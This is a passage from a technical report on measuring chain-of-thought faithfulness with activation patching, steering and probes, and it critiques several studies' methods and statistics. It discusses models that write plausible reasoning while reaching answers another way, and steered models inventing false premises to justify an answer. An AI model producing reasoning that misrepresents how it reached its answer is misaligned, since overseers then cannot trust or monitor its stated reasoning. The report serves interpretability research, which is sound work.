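Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis to the internal components of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

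The four cells are the same as before, but the mediator is now an activation instead of a trace. Restoring an answer measures Pearl's natural indirect effect, which was 0.5 in the Poseidon example. Disrupting an answer measures the indirect effect including the interaction, which was 0.6.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove this relation for transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They also ranked attention heads by each measure. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but only 0.15 in a medium-sized GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task with all the names replaced. They also show that the interaction can grow with how far the activations move, both in the patched component and in the rest of the network. Two reasoning traces usually differ at many tokens, so studies of traces should report both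 directions.

### Three routes from the question to the answer

A trace's activations can change even when its words are held fixed. If an experimenter inserts the original triangle trace after the changed question, the model processes the "13" again with "9 cm" in its context. The layers at that position could compute that the third side should be 15, and the model could use that result in its answer even though the text still contains 13.

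Changing one field in an ordinary prompt, such as the status of an order, changes the keys and values of every later token. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) gives evidence that these later tokens, especially punctuation and other separators, also hold conclusions that depend on the field.

The architecture makes it possible to separate the routes. When the model answers, it can attend to the question's positions and the trace's positions. The keys and values at the question's positions depend only on the question, because attention never looks forward. Those at the trace's positions depend on both the words of the trace and the question before it. We can write the probability of answer B as

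P(B) = f(a, K(b, T(c)))

where a is the question that the answer can attend to, c is the question for which the model wrote the trace, and T(c) is the text of that trace. K(b, T(c)) is the set of keys and values the model computes for that text when question b comes before it. In a normal run, a, b and c are the same question. An experimenter can set them separately, and changing one at a time isolates a route:

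- **Question straight to answer (a):** Save the old trace's keys and values from the old run. Put the old trace under the new question, and overwrite its keys and values with the saved ones.
- **Through the trace's activations (b):** Force the old trace under the new question and save its keys and values. Copy them into a run with the old question and the old trace.
- **Through the trace's text (c):** Put the new trace under the old question without patching anything.

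The table extends the Poseidon example with three new invented numbers, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.85. The other values are the four cells from before.

| a: question the answer sees | b: question behind the keys and values | c: question behind the text | P(B) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 0.20 | |
| new | old | old | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| old | new | old | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| old | old | new | 0.70 | 0.50 |
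| new | new | old | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| old | new | new | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| new | new | new | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The fifth row is the ordinary frozen-trace experiment. Its direct effect of 0.10 combines the first two routes. In this example, 0.06 passes through the trace's positions, 0.03 goes straight from the question to the answer, and the remaining 0.01 is interaction. The loan experiment doesn't separate these two routes either. With the trace frozen, changing the applicant's nationality altered about 15% of recommendations, but the model could have read the nationality from the application or from the hidden states at the trace's words.

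The sixth row shows the result of copying all the keys and values from the new question's own trace into a run with the old question. This combines the text and activation routes, so it can have a larger effect than pasting the new trace as text. The three single-route effects add up to 0.59, and interactions account for the rest of the 0.70 total.

To close a route completely, the patch must cover every trace position at every layer, because the other question could still influence the answer through a single unpatched position. The model must also process at least one new token after the patched positions, such as the marker that closes the reasoning section. Otherwise it would calculate its answer from the last trace position's hidden state, which the patched keys and values don't replace. *SCIT* (2026) reports that in one model that reasons in hidden vectors, patching late-layer values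 in the cache produced the donor's answer in about 63% of cases, and replacing the current hidden state as well raised this to 99%.

Another way to isolate the activation route is to give every question the same trace. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did this in *Reading Between the Dots* by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that add the same number to a different fact, then copied the keys and values at the dots from one run (the donor) to the other. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. The dots are identical in both runs, so the text can't explain the change.

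In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) block routes instead of swapping their contents. Their models count records scattered through a long passage. The researchers keep a finished trace fixed and set the representations of either the records or the trace to zero before the model answers. Zeroing the records blocks the straight route from the records to the answer. Zeroing the trace blocks the other two routes together, so it can't separate the effect of the trace's words from that of extra information in its activations.

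### Lining up two traces

Most patching studies use short prompts of equal length, but two generated traces rarely have the same length or order. Copying by position number could then, for example, put the vector for "13" where the recipient has "the". The model-analysis library *reward-lens* (2026) handles unequal lengths by cutting the donor's activations to the recipient's length and copying them position by position. This works where the texts correspond, but two generated traces can diverge after a few words.

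It is safer to edit as few tokens as possible, as in the triangle example, or to match positions by their role. Shan and colleagues copy the state at the end of one list item to the end of another. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches groups of positions, such as all the question's tokens or all the line breaks and indentation in the response.

Copying keys between positions also requires a correction. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key, so a key saved at position 50 will be wrong at position 53. *Fast to Start, Slow to Finish* (2026), which reuses stored text to save computation, rotates each key to its new position and leaves the values unchanged. If the two questions have different lengths, the keys need this correction even when the trace is identical.

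A donor without a trace is harder still to use, because it has no positions that correspond to the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues patch from a run without a trace into a run with one, matching positions by number. On StrategyQA, their donor prompt contains just the question and a final-answer line, while the recipient also includes facts, sub-questions and evidence. The recipient's reasoning positions therefore mostly line up with the donor's answer line or fall past the donor's end. A drop in the answer's probability could come from losing the reasoning or from inserting vectors that don't belong at those positions. A trace of the same length for a similar question would make a better donor.

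The reverse patch is easier to define. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies the hidden state of one token in a trace into a run with no trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version in which the two prompts differ only in whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning or just the answer. The state saved from the reasoning run replaces the one at the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. Only one position receives a patch, so the traces can be any length. If the model then gets the answer right, that one vector was sufficient in the new setting, but the model may not use it that way when it writes a full trace.

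### What the model recomputes afterwards

Suppose an experimenter changes the hidden state at the "13" after layer 10. If the model then processes the rest of the trace, later tokens can attend to the changed state, and their own states can change as a result. But if the experimenter edits the stored keys and values for the "13" after the model has processed the whole trace, the states already computed for later tokens still reflect the original "13".

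*Models Take Notes at Prefill* found that updating only the stored keys and values of a changed field had no effect on the model's decision when it answered immediately. When the model reasoned before answering, it read the field again, and the same update was enough to change its decision. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) avoids leaving old information behind by patching before a layer computes its attention and stored keys and values, so that later positions can inherit the change.

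If the model continues writing after a patch, the patch can again affect the answer through the text. For example, it might cause the model to write "15" in the next line, and the answer might then depend on that written number. To exclude this route, the experimenter has to force the same words after the patch in both conditions. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* does this with six tokens of shared text.

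Free continuation still helps show whether a patch changes the course of the reasoning. Shan and colleagues move a state from a later list item to an earlier one, then check whether the model skips ahead in its next item and whether it carries on from there without another patch. If the model samples its words at random, such tests need repeated continuations with and without the patch, as in the resampling experiments.

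### Information that has moved and components that fill in

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that patching the trace's positions in a later layer may have no effect if the answer position has already received the trace's information in an earlier one. They therefore treat a low score as evidence about one layer, not as proof that the model bypasses its trace.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) shows how strongly the result of a patch can depend on its position. Liang and Pan trained a small model to do two successive calculations using six hidden reasoning vectors instead of text. When they changed a number needed for the first calculation, copying in the correct state just before the reasoning vectors restored accuracy to as much as 100%. Patching the first vector restored about 80%, and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, but patching the later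 vectors restored nothing. When they changed the number needed only for the second calculation, none of the six vectors helped when patched, but patching the answer position fully restored accuracy, because that number had gone straight to the answer. A study that patched only the last few reasoning vectors would have missed both results.

The remedy is to patch at every layer, and at the question and answer positions as well as those in the trace. If patching one position at a time has no effect, patching all the trace's positions together can show whether the information is spread across them.

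Some components also compensate when a patch disrupts others, which makes the disrupted components look less important than they normally are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. In GPT-2, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring one head that copies the right name raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of all 144 heads. Disrupting the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth.

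Patching groups of components can reveal backup components, but the effects of groups don't add up. Disrupting 26 heads already known to matter for the John-and-Mary task lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but disrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. This is because the other heads favored the wrong name once those 26 were disrupted.

### Unnatural states and misleading directions

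A patch can also change the answer by putting the network into a state it would never normally reach. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of producing a changed run, replacing a name with another and adding random noise to the name's vector. Three attention heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention, but with noise they gave it 26% and the wrong name 21%. The noise disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information, so Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible.

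Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) found an even larger difference between replacement methods in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. Their model, based on Llama-1B, reasons in hidden vectors. Replacing all those vectors with zeros changed 36.9% of its answers, while replacing them with random noise of the same magnitude changed 1.4% and replacing them with average values changed 0.4%. Zeros probably changed more answers because an all-zero vector is so unusual that it disrupts the model. A test using only zeros would have suggested that many answers depended on the vectors' content.

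Patches from real runs are less likely to cause this problem, but they still can. A hidden state for "13" may be normal in its own run but conflict with the activations around it after the patch.

Finer patches bring a different risk. Researchers sometimes suspect that a particular direction in activation space represents a concept, such as the answer the model is leaning towards. They then patch only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. If v is the direction, with length 1, the patched activation is

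patched = recipient + (v·donor − v·recipient) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a direction can change the answer even when the model doesn't use that direction to represent the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the two runs, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero in both runs. The donor activation is (1, 0) and the recipient activation is (−1, 0). Copying the whole donor vector doesn't affect the answer, because it changes only the first number.

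The next patch is along the diagonal direction v = (0.707, 0.707). The donor's component along v is 0.707 and the recipient's is −0.707, so the patch adds 1.414 × v to the recipient, giving (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that neither run produced, so the patch has activated a pathway that played no part in either run and can change the answer.

Comparing the patch with one that copies the whole vector can help detect an illusion, as it does in this example. Another check is to remove the part of v that doesn't affect later layers. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). The two runs have the same value along that direction, so patching it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that such illusions are likely inside MLPs, where many directions have no effect on the output. They consider patches along directions in the whole hidden state less prone to the problem.

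### Controls

Four control patches help to establish what caused an effect:

- **The recipient's own activations.** Copying a run's activations back into the same positions should change nothing, so a change points to a software error. When the activations come from the right run but the model then continues writing, this control also shows how often the outcome happens without a meaningful patch.
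- **Other positions.** Sathyanarayanan and colleagues patch the same number of random positions outside the trace and average over several draws. Some of those positions may belong to the question, which can make this control more disruptive than the patch itself. There may also be too few of them, for example if a trace of 200 tokens follows a question of 60.
- **Noise of the same magnitude.** If random vectors have the same effect as the donor's, the effect probably comes from damage and not from the donor's information.
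- **An unrelated donor.** A trace for another question can carry general signals, such as that the model has finished reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied activations from runs with a trace into runs without one. Donors from randomly chosen questions also moved the output towards the result with a trace, though less than donors from the same question. Only the difference between the two can reflect reasoning about that particular question.

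Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also shift the edges of the patched region by one token to check whether a result depends on exactly where the trace starts or ends.

A search over many patches can turn up large effects by chance. A model with 36 layers and a 200-token trace allows 7,200 patches of a single hidden state. If their effects were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, about 330 would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, the threshold Zhang and Nanda use to detect important heads. Reporting only the best patch makes this worse. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* took the largest effect for each prompt over all layers and a range of positions, and these averaged a perfect 1.000 for every model. As the paper acknowledges, this shows that a strong route exists somewhere, not that every layer contributes equally. Shan and colleagues avoid part of the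 problem by choosing which attention heads to test on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another.

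## What patching and steering experiments have found

### Is the answer settled before the trace?

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes its chain of thought, its activations at the end of the prompt should already contain that answer. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of those activations.

Experimenters tested Gemma-2 9B on four yes-or-no tasks. The model had to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether a social interaction was acceptable, whether two questions were similar, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. At each of the model's 42 layers, the experimenters trained a probe to predict the eventual answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They trained each probe on 100 examples and tested it on 150 new ones.

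The score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe at the best layer scored above 0.9 on every task except logical deduction. Picking the best of 42 layers inflates the score a little, but with 150 test questions the standard error near 0.9 is only about 0.03, so these probes did far better than guessing.

The model therefore leaned towards its final answer from the start, but the lean may not have caused the answer. To test for a causal effect, the experimenters steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to its hidden states:

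steered state = original state + α × w

Positive values of α push the model towards "yes" and negative values push it towards "no". The experimenters took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer, using values of α from −8 to 8. Stronger steering changed more answers. Outside that range, too many responses were incoherent and could not be graded.

GPT-4 then classified 69 steered traces from the sports task. In 34 of them, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. In one of these, the model wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, then called it plausible that he threw one in the Super Bowl. In 31 others, the model supported its answer with a false premise, for example that bicycle kicks are a common way to score in basketball. Steering seems to have affected the answer directly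 in the first group, bypassing the stated reasons, and indirectly through those reasons in the second.

However, the steering stayed on while the model wrote its trace and its answer, so it could have produced the Rooney answer directly, whatever the model had computed before the trace. Steering only the last token of the prompt would better test whether the model had already computed an answer by then. Steering with a random vector of the same length would also show how many answers change just because steering disrupts the model.

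### Did steering change the answer or the facts?

The experimenters offer another explanation for the false premises. Steering affects many features at once, so it may have corrupted the model's knowledge of sport. Steering towards "implausible" might make the model reject claims in general, including the claim that Lionel Messi exists. The model would then be reasoning from false beliefs, and its chain of thought could still be faithful.

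The experimenters think this could explain changes from "plausible" to "implausible", because denying any one premise is enough to make the answer "implausible". The opposite change is harder to explain this way, since the premises have to place the athlete and the action in the same sport. If steering had biased the model toward one sport, that sport would keep coming up, but the model used many different ones. They conclude that the model more likely planned its premises to fit the answer.

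Their three published examples don't require planning, though. In each, the model first names the athlete's real sport and then wrongly assigns the action to it. The sport is already in the text when the model writes the second premise, so a general push towards agreement would be enough to make that premise match the first. Asking the steered model separately whether bicycle kicks are part of basketball would help show whether steering corrupted that fact or led the model to invent an excuse.

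### Answers that form during the trace

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in arithmetic, in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its steps, which for this problem would give B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. Every value was a single digit, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

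For each variable, token position and layer, the researchers trained a separate probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums. The table groups their results for Qwen2.5-7B by the number of calculations needed to find a value. It leaves out one variable that the model didn't need for its answer.

| Calculations needed | Best probe accuracy before the trace | Best probe accuracy during the trace |
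|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 36–51% | 100% |
| 2 | 17–23% | 95–100% |
| 3 | 18% | 100% |

On the two-step problem above, five of the nine models tested had the same accuracy for A before the trace, 17.8%, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common digit. Accuracy for B, which takes only one calculation, ranged from 29% to 67% before the trace and was highest for Qwen2.5-32B. The models therefore seem to have done some of the first calculation early, but they show little sign of having had the final answer.

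A low score doesn't prove the information was absent, because a linear probe can miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form. So the researchers also patched activations, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 two-step problems. They copied the hidden states for one equation, four layers at a time, from a run on another problem with the same layout. They kept the rest of the text fixed and checked whether the next number changed to the other problem's number.

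Patches in the trace could change the final answer, while patches in the question had only a limited effect. The patches that worked were all close to the relevant step, either in the equation the model was completing or in the last equation that stated something it needed. For example, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the trace affected the 5 that the model wrote next, but patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect on it.

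Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces are faithful to the final answer. In this report's terms, they have shown causal use. The fixed text also makes the result less surprising, because "A = 1 + 5" appears just before the answer and the model can finish the sum without the question. This test would not detect an early answer that had shaped the trace, but the probes found little evidence of one.

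### Why the two results are compatible

Both results make sense if models settle on an answer early only when they can reach it in a few steps. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can judge a sentence about sport from factual knowledge, without a reasoning trace. The one Gemma task on which the probes performed poorly was logical deduction, which was also the task most like the one Kudo and colleagues used.

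The experiments also differ in other ways:

| | Gemma-2 9B | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 10 |
| What the probe predicts | The model's own final answer | The correct value of each variable |
| Trace after the intervention | The model writes it freely | The experimenters keep it fixed |

A probe on a yes-or-no task could reach a high AUROC even if the model only leaned slightly towards an answer and hadn't settled on it, whereas the arithmetic probes had to identify an exact digit. The arithmetic study also kept the trace fixed, so it couldn't detect an early answer that influences the final one by changing what the model writes.

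Testing both methods on the same problems while varying only the number of steps would show how much the type of task matters. For now, evidence that a model has an answer early on an easy question is weak evidence that it does on a hard one.

### Can one hidden state supply the answer?

Kudo and colleagues also looked at problems that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong. The probe had often detected the correct value a few steps before the model wrote an incorrect one, so the model's activations might hold a correct solution even when its written chain of thought does not.

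*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested this on the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. When the prompt asked for an answer with no working, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 19.8%. With a chain-of-thought trace, they got 84.6% and 89.2%. The researchers patched the hidden state of one trace token at a time into the last position of the no-working prompt and let the model continue for up to 400 tokens. They tried every token in the trace and about half the layers.

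At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. But a problem counted as recovered if any one of thousands of patches worked. A Llama trace of 172 tokens, about the average length, allows around 2,750 patches over 16 layers. A single patch succeeded much less often, between 18% and 35% of the time on average, depending on the layer. A fairer comparison would sample thousands of ordinary traces per problem and count the problems where at least one trace was right.

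Many successful patches also seem to have made the model start reasoning. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The original trace miscalculated the pears as 0.145 × 200 = 29. When the researchers patched in the hidden state of the word "find" from that trace, the model wrote new working, calculated 290 pears, and reached the correct total of 490. It may have got the answer from this new working rather than from the patched-in state.

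The published success rates suggest that this was common:

| Llama's output after the patch | Share that were correct |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Equations with little text | 51.8% |
| One short step of reasoning | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

We estimate that about five sixths of the successes included some written working, based on these rates and how often each kind of output occurred. For successful patches from the first quarter of the trace, the share was about nine tenths.

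Those early patches were also the most successful. When the model had enough room to write, patching at the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter of the trace recovered 80% of the problems, compared with at most 24% in any later quarter. The trace has hardly begun at that point, so its states are unlikely to contain a finished solution. The 80% is also close to the 84.6% that Llama achieves when the prompt simply asks for reasoning, so the early patches may mostly cause the model to start reasoning.

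States from verbs succeeded more often than states from the results of calculations (41.8% versus 19.2% in Llama). The researchers take this to mean that words hold richer information about the solution than numbers do. But states from verbs were also more likely to make the model write out its reasoning, which by itself would raise their success rate.

The study shows that the contents of the patched state matter. On 100 problems, the researchers replaced the states behind about 65,000 successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% of the patches still worked. Disruption alone therefore doesn't explain most of the successes, but the test doesn't distinguish a signal to start reasoning from information about the particular problem. A state from another problem's trace would be a better control for making that distinction.

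The best evidence for stored answers comes from short outputs. When the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter of the trace recovered the most problems. That left little room for new reasoning, so the patched states probably carried the answer or something close to it. But this result required searching at least 50 combinations of position and layer, because the useful states were in different places on different problems.

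### Choosing states with the answer key

A follow-up study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks and 9,120 questions. The researchers labelled each patched state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. For each question, they averaged the two groups of states and calculated a direction:

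direction = average of recovering states − 0.5 × average of failed states

Before the model generated anything, they rotated the last hidden state of the no-working prompt to point in this direction, without changing its length. They did this once, at layer 29 of Llama's 32 layers or layer 25 of Qwen's 28. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No working | 46% | 52% |
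| With a trace | 69% | 77% |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Average of failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Average direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

The models wrote about 19 tokens when steered with each question's own direction, compared with 197 or 245 for a normal trace. The study concludes that writing a chain of thought is not the shortest route to the correct answer.

The researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction, so the method could give the correct answer even if the trace contained no solution. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the answer is one of two words or a letter from a list. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and half the states in a trace happen to make the model say "yes" while the other half make it say "no". The researchers would use the answer key to label the first half as recovering, and the average of those states would probably push the model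 towards "yes".

Several results fit this explanation. The rotation happens so close to the model's output that it could almost select the answer word directly. On true-or-false expressions, Llama wrote only 3 tokens after the rotation. On questions about causes, Qwen scored 56% without written reasoning and 55% with a reasoning trace, but 86% with directions built from those same traces. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the benefit, which is what would happen if each direction mainly encoded the answer to its own question.

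The researchers could test this by building directions towards a chosen wrong answer. If these directions worked just as well, the high accuracy would mostly reflect the selection. They acknowledge that their method needs the correct answer in advance. When they tried to predict the direction from the no-working prompt alone, accuracy was no better than with no working.

The arithmetic results are harder to dismiss because Llama often wrote short calculations after the rotation, with an average output of 39 tokens on GSM8K. On one problem it answered 121 without showing any work, but after the rotation it calculated $21 + $50 = $71. A vector that encoded only the final number wouldn't explain why the model wrote out the sum. These results suggest that one state can start a brief, useful calculation, though the search for that state used the answer key.

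The study's probes avoid part of the problem because the researchers tested them on questions left out of training. The probes predicted whether a hidden state would be recovering or failed. Their average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, so the two groups of states differ consistently. When the researchers tested each probe on other tasks, the average fell to 0.66 and 0.63. The part of the difference that tasks share could be a signal to start working, which would be useful on many tasks.

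### Smaller parts of the network

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so other studies copy smaller pieces of it. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

Researchers tested two early models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on up to 1,000 GSM8K problems per condition. One prompt contained three worked examples and the other contained only the problem. The researchers copied features from the run with worked examples into the run without them, at the last token of layer 2, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed. Copying 20 features generally raised it in the larger model, but in the smaller one the changes varied widely and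 were often negative.

The features in this experiment came from a prompt with worked examples, and the models wrote no chain of thought. The results therefore concern how those examples affect the model before it answers. They can't show whether a model uses reasoning it wrote itself.

It is also unclear which features mattered. The researchers expected the best results from the features that differed most between the two prompts, but random ones often did better in the larger model. In one comparison, the gain was 1.2 with the selected features and 4.3 with random ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Another possibility is that the features don't match across prompts, since the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt, and feature 12 in one has no particular relation to feature 12 in the other. Unless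 they used the same autoencoder for both runs in a swap, copying features by number would mix unrelated features.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (August 2026) studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 32 simple word problems from the SVAMP dataset. The researchers took each head's output at each token of a written reasoning trace and copied it into a run without a trace, just after the words "The answer is". They measured how far the model's next-token predictions were from those in the run with a trace, on a scale from 0 (identical) to a maximum of 0.693.

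Patching one head at a time made no meaningful difference. The researchers then grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together. This reduced the average distance by about 38%, from 0.3865 to 0.2415. Some of the reduction may come from the selection, because they chose the heads for each problem using the same measure they then reported for it.

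As a control, they patched random vectors into the heads, chose the heads where these worked best, and patched those heads at the same time. This did not reproduce the gain. The control is better than an arbitrary random patch because it includes a similar selection step. But it tried only one random vector in each head, whereas the real patches could use a different activation for each part of speech, which gave them more chances to work.

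The researchers also set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero to test whether the model needed those heads. The table converts the researchers' percentages into numbers of correct answers out of 32.

| Heads set to zero | With a trace | Without a trace | Plain sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen with real trace activations | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen with random vectors | 4 | 2 | 6 |
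| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

In the rows for chosen heads, the heads were selected by distance. Removing the heads chosen with real activations was far worse than removing random ones. But removing the heads chosen with random vectors was nearly as bad, leaving 4 correct answers compared with 0 for those chosen with real activations. If the two sets were equally damaging, all four differences would fall in the same direction by chance about one time in eight. Many of the chosen heads may therefore simply be heads the model is sensitive to.

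The heads also matter for more than reasoning. Without them, the model solved 3 of 32 plain sums, such as 14 + 312, compared with 11 when they were intact. In some responses it omitted the phrase "The answer is", and it mixed up the problem and the example in the prompt. The researchers therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning, not as a circuit devoted to it.

### The CoT Mediation Index

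These experiments ask whether a trace's activations can change an answer when they are moved into another run. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues try to measure how much the answer depends on them where they are. At one layer, they patch the trace's positions from a run without a trace, then patch random positions outside the trace as a control. If D and C are the resulting drops in the log-probability of a reference answer, their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is

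CMI = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

If a patch raises the log-probability, they count the drop as zero. They set the index to zero if D + C is below 0.0001 and never divide by less than 0.001.

Suppose patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 1.5 and patching other positions lowers it by 0.5. The index (CMI) is then (1.5 − 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. CMI ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers call 1 − CMI the "bypass" score, which is also 0.5 here.

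The index compares the two drops but doesn't show how large they are. Drops of 0.0015 and 0.0005 would also give 0.5, although neither would noticeably affect the answer. If patching the trace lowered the log-probability by 3 and patching random positions lowered it by 4, the index would be 0, indicating a complete bypass, even though the trace patch would have made the answer 20 times less likely. This can happen when the random positions fall in the question.

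### Near-zero scores

On StrategyQA, the average index over all layers was low for every model:

| Model | Average CMI | Share of scores above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

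Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible reasoning while getting their answers another way. They also conclude that reasoning training matters more than size, because Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored higher than the much larger phi-4. But the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish which difference caused the gap in scores.

The published profiles cover only 20 questions per model. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so 20 questions give 720 scores, and 0.14% of 720 is a single score. For the average to be 0.0014, that score must have been close to 1, the maximum. The formula gives exactly 1 whenever patching the trace causes a small drop and patching the other positions causes none. The whole result for this model could therefore come from a tiny effect on one question.

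Counting negative drops as zero also distorts the averages. If patching had no real effect and the drops varied at random around zero, some scores would be positive and none negative, so the average would be above zero. The researchers call a layer "active" if its average is above zero, so one positive score in 20 is enough. Publishing the original drops, including the negative ones, would show which effects were real.

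The published table contains at least one error. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, with an average of 0.0107, 32 layers and activity in layers 29 to 31. Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so its row is probably a copy of phi-2's. The paper nevertheless uses Qwen3-0.6B as its main example of a model that relies on its reasoning in late layers.

### What the index was measuring

A more basic problem is that the models didn't write the reasoning. For StrategyQA, it came from the dataset, followed by the reference answer. The index therefore measures how the probability of that answer depends on supplied text. The models might use their own reasoning more or less than they use this text.

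The mismatched donor described in the previous section adds to the problem. The paper does not explain what replaces the hidden states at trace positions past the donor's end.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, produced what the researchers call a near-total bypass. They tested ten questions, each with a true answer and a false one, and 17 of the 20 scores were exactly zero. But the prompts added only "Let's think step by step", followed immediately by the answer, so there was no reasoning to bypass and we should expect scores near zero.

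On GSM8K, where the prompts contained complete worked solutions, DialoGPT-large, an old conversational model, averaged about 0.37 on 20 problems, compared with 0.0137 on StrategyQA. Five problems scored zero, and the highest score was 0.868. The researchers describe the zeros as consistent with post-hoc rationalisation, but the model hadn't written those solutions either. The problem with the highest score had a baseline log-probability of −16.9 for the correct answer, or about 1 in 20 million. The index can therefore be high for an answer that the model would almost never produce.

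Even an accurately measured patching effect of zero would not show that the model bypasses its chain of thought, because the researchers warn that information from the chain may already have moved elsewhere in an earlier layer.

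## What a small or a large effect does not show

Models that use their chains of thought in very different ways can give identical test results. The table describes eight idealised models. Each model always changes its answer when the question changes and it writes a new chain of thought, so the total effect is 1 in every row. The last column shows whether the answer changes when the model has to answer without a chain of thought.

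| How the model gets its answer | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Changes without a trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out in the trace | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Works it out in the trace, steered by a hint it never mentions | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Knows the answer, but derives it and reports the result | 0 | 1 | no |
| Picks an answer first, writes it in the trace and copies it | 0 | 1 | no |
| Uses whichever of the question or the trace gives it a reason | 0 | 0 | no |
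| Ignores the trace | 1 | 0 | no |
| Spots wrong steps and redoes them | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Uses the trace only as room for extra computation | 1 | 0 | yes |

The effect sizes follow from the models' descriptions. For example, the model that redoes wrong steps treats a swapped trace as a mistake and recalculates from the question. Its direct and indirect effects are therefore the same as those of a model that ignores its trace, even though it can't get the answer without written working.

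### When the model already knows the answer

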